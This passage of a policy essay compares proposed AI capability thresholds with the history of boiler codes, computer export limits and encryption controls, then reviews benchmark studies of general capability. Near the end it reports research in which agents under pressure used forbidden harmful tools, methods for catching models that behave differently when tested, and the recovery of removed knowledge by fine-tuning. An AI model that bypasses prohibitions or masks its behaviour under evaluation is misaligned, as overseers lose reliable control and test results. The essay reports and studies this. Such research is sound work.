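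Explosions and deaths on the western rivers fell markedly over the next few years. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because Congress had acted after an unusually bad run of disasters, and railways were beginning to take passengers from the boats. Inspection also did not always work. The *Sultana* was badly overloaded and had a hurried patch on a leaking boiler when it exploded near Memphis in 1865, killing more than a thousand people.

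The 1852 law regulated only one application of steam power. It did not cover factories, and it exempted ferries and tugs, even though their boilers could burst in the same way. Congress brought most of the exempt vessels under the rules in 1871. On land, owners relied mainly on insurers such as the Hartford Steam Boiler company, which had been inspecting its customers' boilers since the 1860s. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state passed a law in 1907 that led to detailed rules for boilers in most kinds of premises. Other states then wrote their own rules, so a boiler built legally in one state could be illegal in another.

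The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a common code in 1915. Its main formula for a cylindrical boiler was

maximum pressure = (strength of the metal × thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. The safety factor was 5, so in theory the boiler could withstand five times its permitted pressure. For a boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plates of steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and seams 80% as strong as the plate, the limit is 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. The formula has no term for what the steam will drive, so a laundry and a sawmill with identical boilers get the same limit.

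ASME added rules for unheated vessels, such as compressed-air tanks, in 1925. A vessel's purpose still matters in some cases. Massachusetts exempted boilers in private homes, and ASME's rules are stricter for a vessel that will hold a lethal gas, a use the buyer has to disclose.

Europe's Pressure Equipment Directive now has explicit safety categories based on the same kind of measurement. For a tank of gas, the category depends on the type of gas and on the maximum pressure in bar multiplied by the volume in litres. A 100-litre tank at 5 bar comes to 500, which puts it in Category III if the gas is explosive or toxic and Category II if it is inert. Higher categories generally require more outside inspection.

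Hartford recorded several hundred boiler explosions a year in the United States in the early 1900s, with a few hundred deaths. Such explosions later became rare, although boilers ran at much higher pressures. This decline is weak evidence for the code, because factories were also switching to electric motors after 1915. A factory that bought its power no longer needed a steam engine, and the boilers that replaced it stood in a few large power stations with trained staff. Better steel, welding and insurance inspections must have helped as well. Physical tests provide stronger evidence for the code, because engineers can calculate the pressure at which a vessel should burst, then burst one to check.

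### Whether AI has a pressure gauge

These cases support a limited version of the view that safety categories can apply to capabilities. Regulators classified boilers and circuits by a measurable property because that property caused harm in many different uses. But they gave up on a low general voltage limit and never tried to classify steam power as a whole.

The computing power used to train a model is more like a boiler's size than its pressure. A test of whether the model can break into real software is closer to a measure of pressure. But too much pressure bursts a boiler whatever its owner intends, whereas the harm from a skilled model often depends on what its user intends. Inspectors also know roughly what load a boiler will face, and a safety factor of 5 works because that load doesn't adapt to the design. People trying to misuse a model can adapt, for example by rephrasing a request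 it refused.

Access may be a better counterpart to voltage for AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the property that matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they recommend the security principle of giving each user or program only the access it needs. A company can list which files an agent may delete, how much money it may spend and which machines it may control. Those permissions limit the damage from a mistake whether the agent is booking flights or repairing code, as long as it can't get around them. They are much less useful for a model that only answers questions, because the user can act on the answers in the outside world.

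Lasers appear on economists' lists of general-purpose technologies, and their safety classes account for both the hazard and its safeguards. The classes run from 1 to 4 according to the radiation that can reach a person. A disc drive is usually Class 1, safe in normal use, even when the laser inside could damage an eye, because the housing blocks the beam. A technician who opens the housing has to take the precautions required for the laser itself. An AI system could similarly have one category with its safeguards and another for the model without them. The second would apply if the developer published the weights.

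The laser's housing is a physical barrier, though, and an engineer can measure what gets through it. Boilers were heavy and came from a limited number of workshops, so an inspector could stamp each one. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments can control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another copy.

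An AI threshold would also need evidence like the Franklin Institute's, which connected a reading on a gauge with the failure of a boiler. A high score on a biology exam doesn't establish that a model would help someone make a weapon. Researchers can get better evidence by giving people a safe version of the dangerous task and comparing how well they do with the model and without it.

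## How computers and encryption were controlled by capability

From 1991 to 2006 the US Commerce Department rated computers by their calculated speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and required an export licence for many sales above a limit. The rating was the same whether the buyer wanted to forecast the weather or design a warhead. AI has no comparable measure. In the 1990s the government also controlled encryption software, largely by the length of its keys. Few other rules have come as close to a capability threshold for a general-purpose technology, and officials had to loosen both sets of controls repeatedly.

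### How to rate a computer

The formal name of the measure was composite theoretical performance. An exporter could work it out from a computer's design without switching the machine on. For a single processing unit, the formula was

theoretical performance = operations per microsecond × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

Word length is the number of binary digits in each value the unit works on. A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds. Each additional processor counted for slightly less than the first. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists an Intel chip rated at 1,283 MTOPS on its own. Each further chip added about 1,100, so a machine with eight chips was rated at 8,983.

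Officials always considered other factors besides speed. In January 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while the government essentially banned sales to Iran and Libya. China, Russia, India and Israel were in the third tier, where civilian buyers could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers needed a licence for machines from 2,000 MTOPS.

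*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limits rose. The figures below from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in third-tier countries.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
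| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, which is close to one doubling a year.

### Desktops above the line

By October 1999, two chips for ordinary desktop computers had passed 2,000 MTOPS, the limit for military buyers in the third tier. AMD's Athlon rated 2,130, and Motorola's G4, which Apple used in its new desktop, rated 2,469. Apple used this in an advertisement that showed its computer surrounded by tanks. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000, so many would have exceeded even the 1996 civilian limit.

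The government kept raising the limit so that it wouldn't cover widely available computers. It chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because manufacturers expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 processors.

Officials acknowledged that the computers they released from controls had military uses. In 1999 the President told Congress that the armed forces used computers of every speed in virtually all military work, and that no limit could separate the militarily useful machines from the rest. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the speed of the Athlon. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report on the new limit covered only 22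 of them.

Officials had raised the limits because they judged that faster machines were too common to control. By their reasoning, a computer that could help to design a fighter was still just as useful for that, but refusing to sell it no longer kept it from anyone, so the hazard was the same and the marginal risk had fallen. That is a reasonable basis for a limit if the machines are common. But GAO found in 1999 that no law or regulation defined "widely available", and that eight-processor computers had only just gone on sale when officials called them uncontrollable.

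Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking several together. By 2000, engineers had built clusters of freely available computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". But clusters took a lot of labour to run, and some problems can't be divided among many machines to solve at once. GAO's experts thought a limit on single machines could still work for military problems of that kind.

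### Why officials replaced the measure

The rating also became a worse guide to what a computer could do. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. Experts who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They recommended reviewing any such measure every two years.

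GAO described several alternatives, which had weaknesses similar to those of AI tests. Officials could have counted processors, but the industry didn't agree on what a processor was. They could have timed each computer on a standard task, but the result would have changed with the operating system, and designers could have found ways around the test. They could also have rated a computer by the speed its owner could eventually reach. A machine with four processor slots might ship with only one filled and fall below the limit, although the buyer could fill the other three later. Rating it as if all the slots were full resembles the definition of capability used here, which assumes a well-equipped model. Critics replied that buyers could still link machines together or install faster chips.

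The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its formula for measuring computer performance in 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted the short calculations that cheap chips used to handle sound and video, which could overstate the chips' scientific usefulness by a factor of two. The old formula also failed to distinguish these chips properly from vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were more valuable for national security work.

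The new measure counted only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and multiplied the rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so vector machines needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and other machines above 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The measure was easier to calculate than the old one and probably closer to the harm officials cared about.

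Officials were less careful with the bottom of the scale. They converted a separate anti-terrorism limit of 6 MTOPS to the new units and kept it, even though 6 MTOPS was roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985.

### What the computer controls achieved and cost

At first, at least, the controls covered computers that buyers could not easily get elsewhere. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on a study from September 1998, concluded that third-tier countries could not obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. The rules also gave the United States grounds to demand that machines be returned or moved. Russia evaded the rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons centre, but after two years of negotiations it agreed to move the computers to a commercial site. A Sun Microsystems computer that had reached a Chinese military institute went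 back to the United States.

Nobody established whether these controls slowed a weapons programme. The researchers whose 1998 study supported the government's decisions asked the security agencies which countries could make productive use of fast computers, and received few answers. An Energy Department study that year found that the benefit of fast computers to a nuclear programme depended on the weapon's complexity and on good test data, which a computer could not supply.

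The direct cost of the controls seems to have been modest. Third-tier countries bought only about 6% of the high performance computers that the United States exported between January 1996 and September 1997, and American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales there to foreign competitors. Companies still argued that lost exports would eventually reduce their spending on research. Outdated limits also wasted inspectors' time. In January 2002 about 700 inspections of exported computers were overdue, including some of machines no longer fast enough to need a licence.

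### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government listed strong encryption alongside weapons. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that exporters of listed items generally needed a separate licence for each transaction. Products with 40-bit keys usually qualified for the lighter controls on commercial goods.

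Key length is an unusually good measure of a capability. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Key length is a poor measure if the encryption method has a flaw that lets an attacker skip the search, and AI models found new weaknesses in cryptography in 2026.

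The government worried that foreign spies and criminals could use encryption to keep secrets. But long keys protected a bank's customers in the same way, so the limit on key length restricted the property that made the product worth buying.

President Clinton moved most encryption products from the weapons list to the commercial list in November 1996. His order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), controlled the software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information it might convey. This is one of the clearest statements that a government can regulate software for what it can do. The order also allowed the controls to continue even where foreign companies sold comparable products, the opposite of the reasoning behind the computer limits.

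The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996) put the order into practice that December. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. The government also used the key-length threshold to change how companies designed their products. Companies could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they committed to building or selling "key recovery" systems, which would let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's knowledge. They had to renew this permission every six months and show progress each time.

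The rule let anyone export a printed book of encryption source code, but still restricted exporting the same code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of the source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and legally rebuilt the program.

The limits lasted only a few more years. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) announced that companies could export products with any key length to non-government users after a technical review. The policy still excluded countries on the government's terrorism list, such as Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) also allowed exports of retail products to foreign governments. The controls now depended more on the buyer and the type of product than on key length.

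The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, since American companies dominated the software market and often sold weakened versions overseas. How much intelligence this produced is largely secret, but the drawbacks are easier to see. Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council, which had studied the subject for two years at the request of Congress, warned that strict controls would encourage foreign competitors. The Council recommended making 56-bit products easily exportable and raising the limit periodically. It also wanted policy to promote encryption because businesses, individuals and the government all needed protection.

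Some of the damage came to light in 2015, when researchers found that many websites still supported the weak keys once required for export, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. The limit had ended about 15 years earlier, but programmers had left the weakened option in place. A developer who weakens a general-purpose system to meet a threshold may leave legitimate users less safe long after the threshold is gone.

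### The computer that runs everything except one program

The export rules limited who could buy a fast computer or a long encryption key. Copyright holders instead wanted a computer that would run every program except those that copied music and films. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, the writer and digital rights campaigner Doctorow (2011) argued that nobody knows how to build such a computer.

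In Doctorow's view, a computer is more like a wheel than a car. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but no legislator would demand a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A legislator could sensibly ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. People tend to think of programs the same way, as features that a manufacturer can leave out of a computer.

Doctorow also used the example of the electric motor, which Ng later made central to the argument for regulating applications. People don't worry that a blender might run a dishwashing program. But a manufacturer selling a single-purpose appliance based on a computer, such as a games console, usually includes a complete computer and adds software to stop the owner from running anything else. Doctorow calls the result a computer with spyware. In one case, Sony put hidden software on six million music CDs. The software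 detected attempts to read the songs and shut down the programs responsible.

Doctorow's example of radio is a problem for the view that safety categories belong only on products. Regulators used to assume that a radio's properties were fixed at the factory, so a baby monitor would always be a baby monitor. But a software-controlled radio can become an air traffic transmitter when someone loads a different program. An inspector who approved the radio for its intended purpose would have assessed only its original program.

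A proof published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 supports part of this argument. It shows that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A perfect detector for programs that send spam cannot exist, because it could be used to find out whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. To test a program, someone could write a second program that runs the first one cut off from the network and sends a single spam message if the first one finishes. The second program would send spam only if the first one finished, so the detector's result for the second program would show whether the first one ever finishes.

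The theorem is about all possible programs, but a programmer can still prove that a particular short program never sends email. A cautious detector could also reject any program it cannot prove harmless, though it would then reject many harmless programs.

A surrounding system can avoid the problem altogether. A phone can refuse to run software without an approved company's digital signature, and a firewall can block outgoing mail from any program. Doctorow mentions signatures himself, but he objects that such locks take control away from the owner and that governments have to ban people from examining or removing them. This is a serious argument about the drawbacks of restrictions and who should control them, but it doesn't show that restrictions are impossible.

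### What carries over to AI

An email assistant built on a general-purpose model is much like Doctorow's appliance. It contains the whole model, and its instructions and filters are the locks. Users who download the model's weights can remove these safeguards. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, users can only try to get around them with prompts.

Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a model that gives answers of limited length to prompts of limited length, because a tester could in principle try every prompt. In practice there are far too many. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments has about 10 to the power of 470 possible prompts that are 100 fragments long. But the theorem does apply to any programs that a model writes and runs.

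In one respect, a model is easier to restrict than a computer, which can run any program that fits in its memory. A model has only the abilities its training produced, so its developer can try to leave out a particular ability, although dual-use knowledge is hard to separate from other knowledge.

The export controls show that officials can administer a threshold for a general-purpose technology if the measure is simple. Exporters calculated a computer's speed, and officials had ten days to object to a proposed sale. The EU's threshold for training computation is convenient for the same reason. But calculated speed became a poor guide to military value within about a decade, and training computation could become a poor guide to capability as quickly if developers keep finding more efficient methods.

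A threshold based on a dangerous ability should stay accurate for longer, but it too becomes less useful once the ability is common. When fast computers became common, officials raised the limit, and in 2000 GAO recommended that the Defense Department also determine what countermeasures it needed against countries that had obtained fast machines anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for resilience. A government that sets a capability threshold for AI would do well to plan such defences from the start.

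Officials could calculate an exported computer's performance from its design, but nobody can calculate an AI model's ability to find security flaws that way. Published model weights are also more like encryption software than like computers, because officials can't take them back, whereas the United States could get a computer back from China.

Developers who keep their weights private have one advantage over the computer exporters. GAO's experts doubted that the government could monitor computers remotely after a sale, and said that even with monitoring, it could not tell what the owner was using them for. A company that runs its own model can read requests as they arrive and close an account if it finds a suspicious pattern.

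## Whether AI has one general capability: evidence from test scores

AI models have no formula like the one that rated computers for export, but researchers have models' scores on dozens of benchmark tests, in subjects from school mathematics to software repair. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the rest, a regulator could use a single number to identify the models that need attention, and a label on the whole model would be reasonable. If the scores vary independently, the regulator would need a separate test for each dangerous ability.

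### How to find a general factor

Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. He proposed a general factor, g, to explain the pattern, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

To look for a single general capability, researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in an exact straight-line relationship, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The researchers then rescale the scores so that each test varies by the same amount, and find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests that captures as much of the variation as possible.

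The calculation is simple if every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. With n tests,

share of variation in the first component = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

Each of the n tests contributes one unit of variation, so the total is n. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the component's size is 1 + (n − 1)r, and dividing by n gives its share of the total. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.72 give (1 + 9 × 0.72) ÷ 10, or about 75%, while ten unrelated tests give 10%. The share also depends on the number of tests, and two tests with a correlation of 0.72 give 86%. Percentages from studies that use different numbers of tests are not directly comparable.

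*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. This component also strongly predicts school results and job performance. Krakauer distinguishes this well-established statistical finding from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it, which many psychologists dispute.

Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that tests might instead correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If each test adds up a random 72 of 100 unrelated skills, any two tests share about 52 skills, which gives a correlation of about 52 ÷ 72, or 0.72. Ten such tests would produce the same 75% component, even though the example contains no general ability.

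### One large dimension in AI scores

Several recent studies have treated AI models as test-takers. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found one factor, which correlated above 0.76 with every benchmark. Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five core tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately, which gave 96 configurations with scores on all twelve tests. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which covered many more models.

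| Study | Models or configurations | Tests | Share captured by one dimension | Share if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% | 8% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 8% |

Chance can make some dimensions look larger than others, so researchers compare each dimension with those found in random data of the same shape. In Zhu's data, the first dimension accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 tests, while in random data it rarely reached 1.8. The second accounted for 0.9, below the 1.6 that chance could produce, so by this standard the data had only one dimension.

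A second check by Zhu gave a different answer. Zhu hid the scores on one test at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven. For four tests of professional and office-style work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain. It disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though those fitted the data less well. A single number therefore captures most of what these tests measure, but probably not all of it.

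### Why the percentages may be too high

Models improve every year, so comparing old models with new ones makes almost any two abilities look related. Suppose a model's release date accounts for 72% of the variation on each of ten tests, and the remaining variation is unrelated from test to test. The tests will all correlate at 0.72, and one dimension will again capture 75% of the total variation. But among models released on the same day, a score on one test would not help predict scores on the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns about this effect in its own comparisons, where the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

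Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date by adjusting every score for it. The leading factor's share of the variation the tests shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations, and the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. But a single factor was still dominant after the adjustment, so release dates do not seem to explain everything.

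The dominant factor in test scores may also reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that on one public leaderboard this factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This gives psychologists a reason to doubt that the factor measures an ability, but it may matter less to regulators. If bigger models do get better at everything, size is a useful warning sign whatever the explanation.

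The models are also related to one another in ways that human test-takers usually aren't. Krakauer points out that developers train them on overlapping internet text, design each to improve on the last, and aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. But when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the leading factor's share went up, so near-duplicates do not explain Zhu's result.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to break up. On a set of four tests, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models specialised for reasoning. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm the change. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still had one dominant dimension, although a break-up should be easiest to see there.

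Individual abilities can still depart from the general pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing shape in a grid. Scores on the puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a high average is good at everything. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that its scores contain substantial measurement noise, so ordinary rankings also need some caution.

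### Capability indices

A capability index puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They filled the gaps with an assumption about how scores depend on ability:

expected score = S(a × (C − D))

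C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. S is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. A computer finds the values of a, C and D that best fit the known scores.

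Ho and colleagues say that no single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities. They used one for simplicity, then looked at where its predictions were wrong. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software repair and worse on a test that involved images, while several of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the underlying data, in which the first component explained about half of the variation. That is well below the figures in the table, perhaps because the tests were more varied. Zhu, for example, had left out the only benchmark with images. A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models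 at one end were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five most extreme models at that end were all versions of Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do that work because customers want all of the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and that did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

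The question of whether AI has one general capability is close to the dispute between realists and pluralists about intelligence, except that researchers can test it. If a model's abilities all depend on one general capability, a safety label would fit the whole model. If a dangerous ability instead comes from particular training that the developer could identify and perhaps leave out, a label on that ability would be more accurate.

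A general index can also miss a dangerous specialised model. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own field, so a model trained only to design viruses could rank near the bottom. To judge claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, Epoch AI calculated a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. A regulator interested in hacking would presumably use that index instead of the general one.

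### Whether dangerous knowledge follows general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests meant to measure AI safety measure general capability instead. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of results on twelve standard benchmarks, which captured 70.8% of the variation. About half of the safety tests closely tracked this score.

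The table gives some of the results. The sign for hazardous knowledge is reversed, so a positive number means that more capable models had more of it.

| What a higher score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| More knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 0.88 |
| More knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 0.86 |
| More knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 0.81 |
| Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
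| Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| More resistance to prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Less tendency to repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. AI models' hazardous biological knowledge correlated with their general capability at least as strongly. This is the best statistical support for applying a safety category to a whole model, because it suggests that a regulator could predict one kind of hazard from tests unrelated to weapons.

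General capability would predict cybersecurity knowledge only roughly. If the relationship were linear with a correlation of 0.86, general capability would explain 74% (0.86 squared) of the variation in cybersecurity knowledge, but predictions for individual models would still typically miss by about half the spread in scores. That is accurate enough for choosing which models to test more thoroughly, but not for judging whether a model is dangerous.

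The sample also ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. The hazard tests were multiple-choice exams, which measure a model's knowledge rather than its ability to give practical help with an attack.

Ren and colleagues also compared capability with training computation, which they estimated as six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Among models without chat training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.965. Training computation therefore predicted general capability very well in that sample, better than Ng's comparison with a motor's horsepower implies. But the models came from a period when developers improved them mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. The link has probably weakened since then, because less of the progress has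 come from initial training.

### Safety scores do not reduce to one number

A regulator might also want an index of how safe a model is. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the answers of 192 models to about 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. It uses the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks.

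For the 134 models with complete results, a single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context, such as risky medical questions. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. One version of the chance comparison supported only two factors, so the exact number is debatable, but no version supported a single safety ability.

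Part of the reason is that some safety tests reward opposite behaviour. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that sound harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the refusal tests and zero on the other, and averaging the scores would hide this conflict.

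*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reached a similar result with tests of AI agents. Across 18 models, the largest component accounted for 48.7% of the variation in scores, but it mixed safety with general ability. Models that scored higher on this component tended to do better on the other measures but worse at resisting harmful tasks. When the analysis used ranks instead of raw scores, no component was clearly larger than chance would produce.

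Most of these tests measure how a model responds to a request. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tries to measure what an agent would do if it already had a dangerous capability. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a task and two simulated tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and increasingly urgent messages press the agent to finish. The benchmark runs every scenario with six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a threat to replace the agent.

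On average, the agents eventually used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of cases. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the same warnings. A model's safety in these scenarios was almost unrelated to its capability, with a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety and its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

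That figure is weak evidence of independence. Even with 20 models, a correlation of 0.10 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.36 to 0.52. Popularity with voters is also a loose measure of ability, which tends to hide part of any real relationship. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between general capability and ratings on an earlier version of the site. Still, the result fits their finding that knowledge follows general capability far more closely than behaviour does.

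Studies of dangerous subjects support the same conclusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found no clear link between models' hazardous biological knowledge and how often they refused harmful requests. *FUSE* (2026) examined 12 commercial models and measured knowledge, defences and the severity of any harmful answers separately. Models with similar knowledge had very different defences, and models with strong defences did not necessarily give milder answers when those defences failed. Some of the protection came from the service a company ran around its model, which in the most extreme case silently dropped 78.6% of requests.

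A capability label and a safeguard label would therefore give different information, just as a laser's hazard rating can differ with and without its housing. A regulator who knew only that a model was highly capable could make a fair guess at how much hazardous knowledge it contained, but not at how easily users could obtain it.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found a partial way to detect models that behave unusually well during a test. They told models to be extra cautious on only some of the questions, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of the altered runs but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A model that changed its behaviour on every question would leave no such pattern, so an inspector would need its earlier results for comparison. The models had also been told to change their behaviour, and one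 that did so on its own might be harder to catch.

### Abilities that rise together but may come apart

The choice of tests can create a general factor or hide an exception to it. Suppose a set of ten tests contains nine on coding, which all correlate with each other at 0.9, and one on biology, which is uncorrelated with the rest. The first component will capture (1 + 8 × 0.9) ÷ 10, or 82%, of the variation, but will contain no information about biology. Real sets of tests are less lopsided, but companies and researchers mostly publish tests of skills that customers want, and few of those skills resemble making a pathogen. A large general factor is reassuring evidence about a dangerous ability only if the set includes a good test of that ability.

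Even with perfect tests and thousands of unrelated models, a developer couldn't tell from a correlation of 0.88 across models whether one particular model could lose its knowledge of viruses and still write code just as well. Households that own a dishwasher are more likely to own a car because both cost money, but a family can still sell the car and keep the dishwasher. Similarly, models that know more about viruses may also write better code because their developers had more computing power, text and staff.

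Whether AI abilities are separable determines how much a safety limit on one capability would affect a model's other uses. A developer could meet a limit on biological weapons knowledge and still sell a good email assistant only if the two abilities are separable. Otherwise, the limit would restrict the whole model. To find out, researchers have to change one model, for instance by removing hazardous material from its training data, and then test which other abilities it has lost. Leaderboards can't settle the question because they compare finished models that differ in hundreds of ways.

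## Experiments on dangerous capabilities

Researchers can test whether a dangerous capability can be separated from general ability by training two models that differ in one respect, such as whether their training text included virology. To learn whether the capability makes any difference to the people who use the model, researchers have to recruit people, give half of them a model, and compare what the two groups achieve, because the first experiment involves only models.

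### Leaving a subject out

Developers add most safeguards after training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or trying to erase knowledge from it. The knowledge usually remains, and someone who has the weights can recover it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen text.

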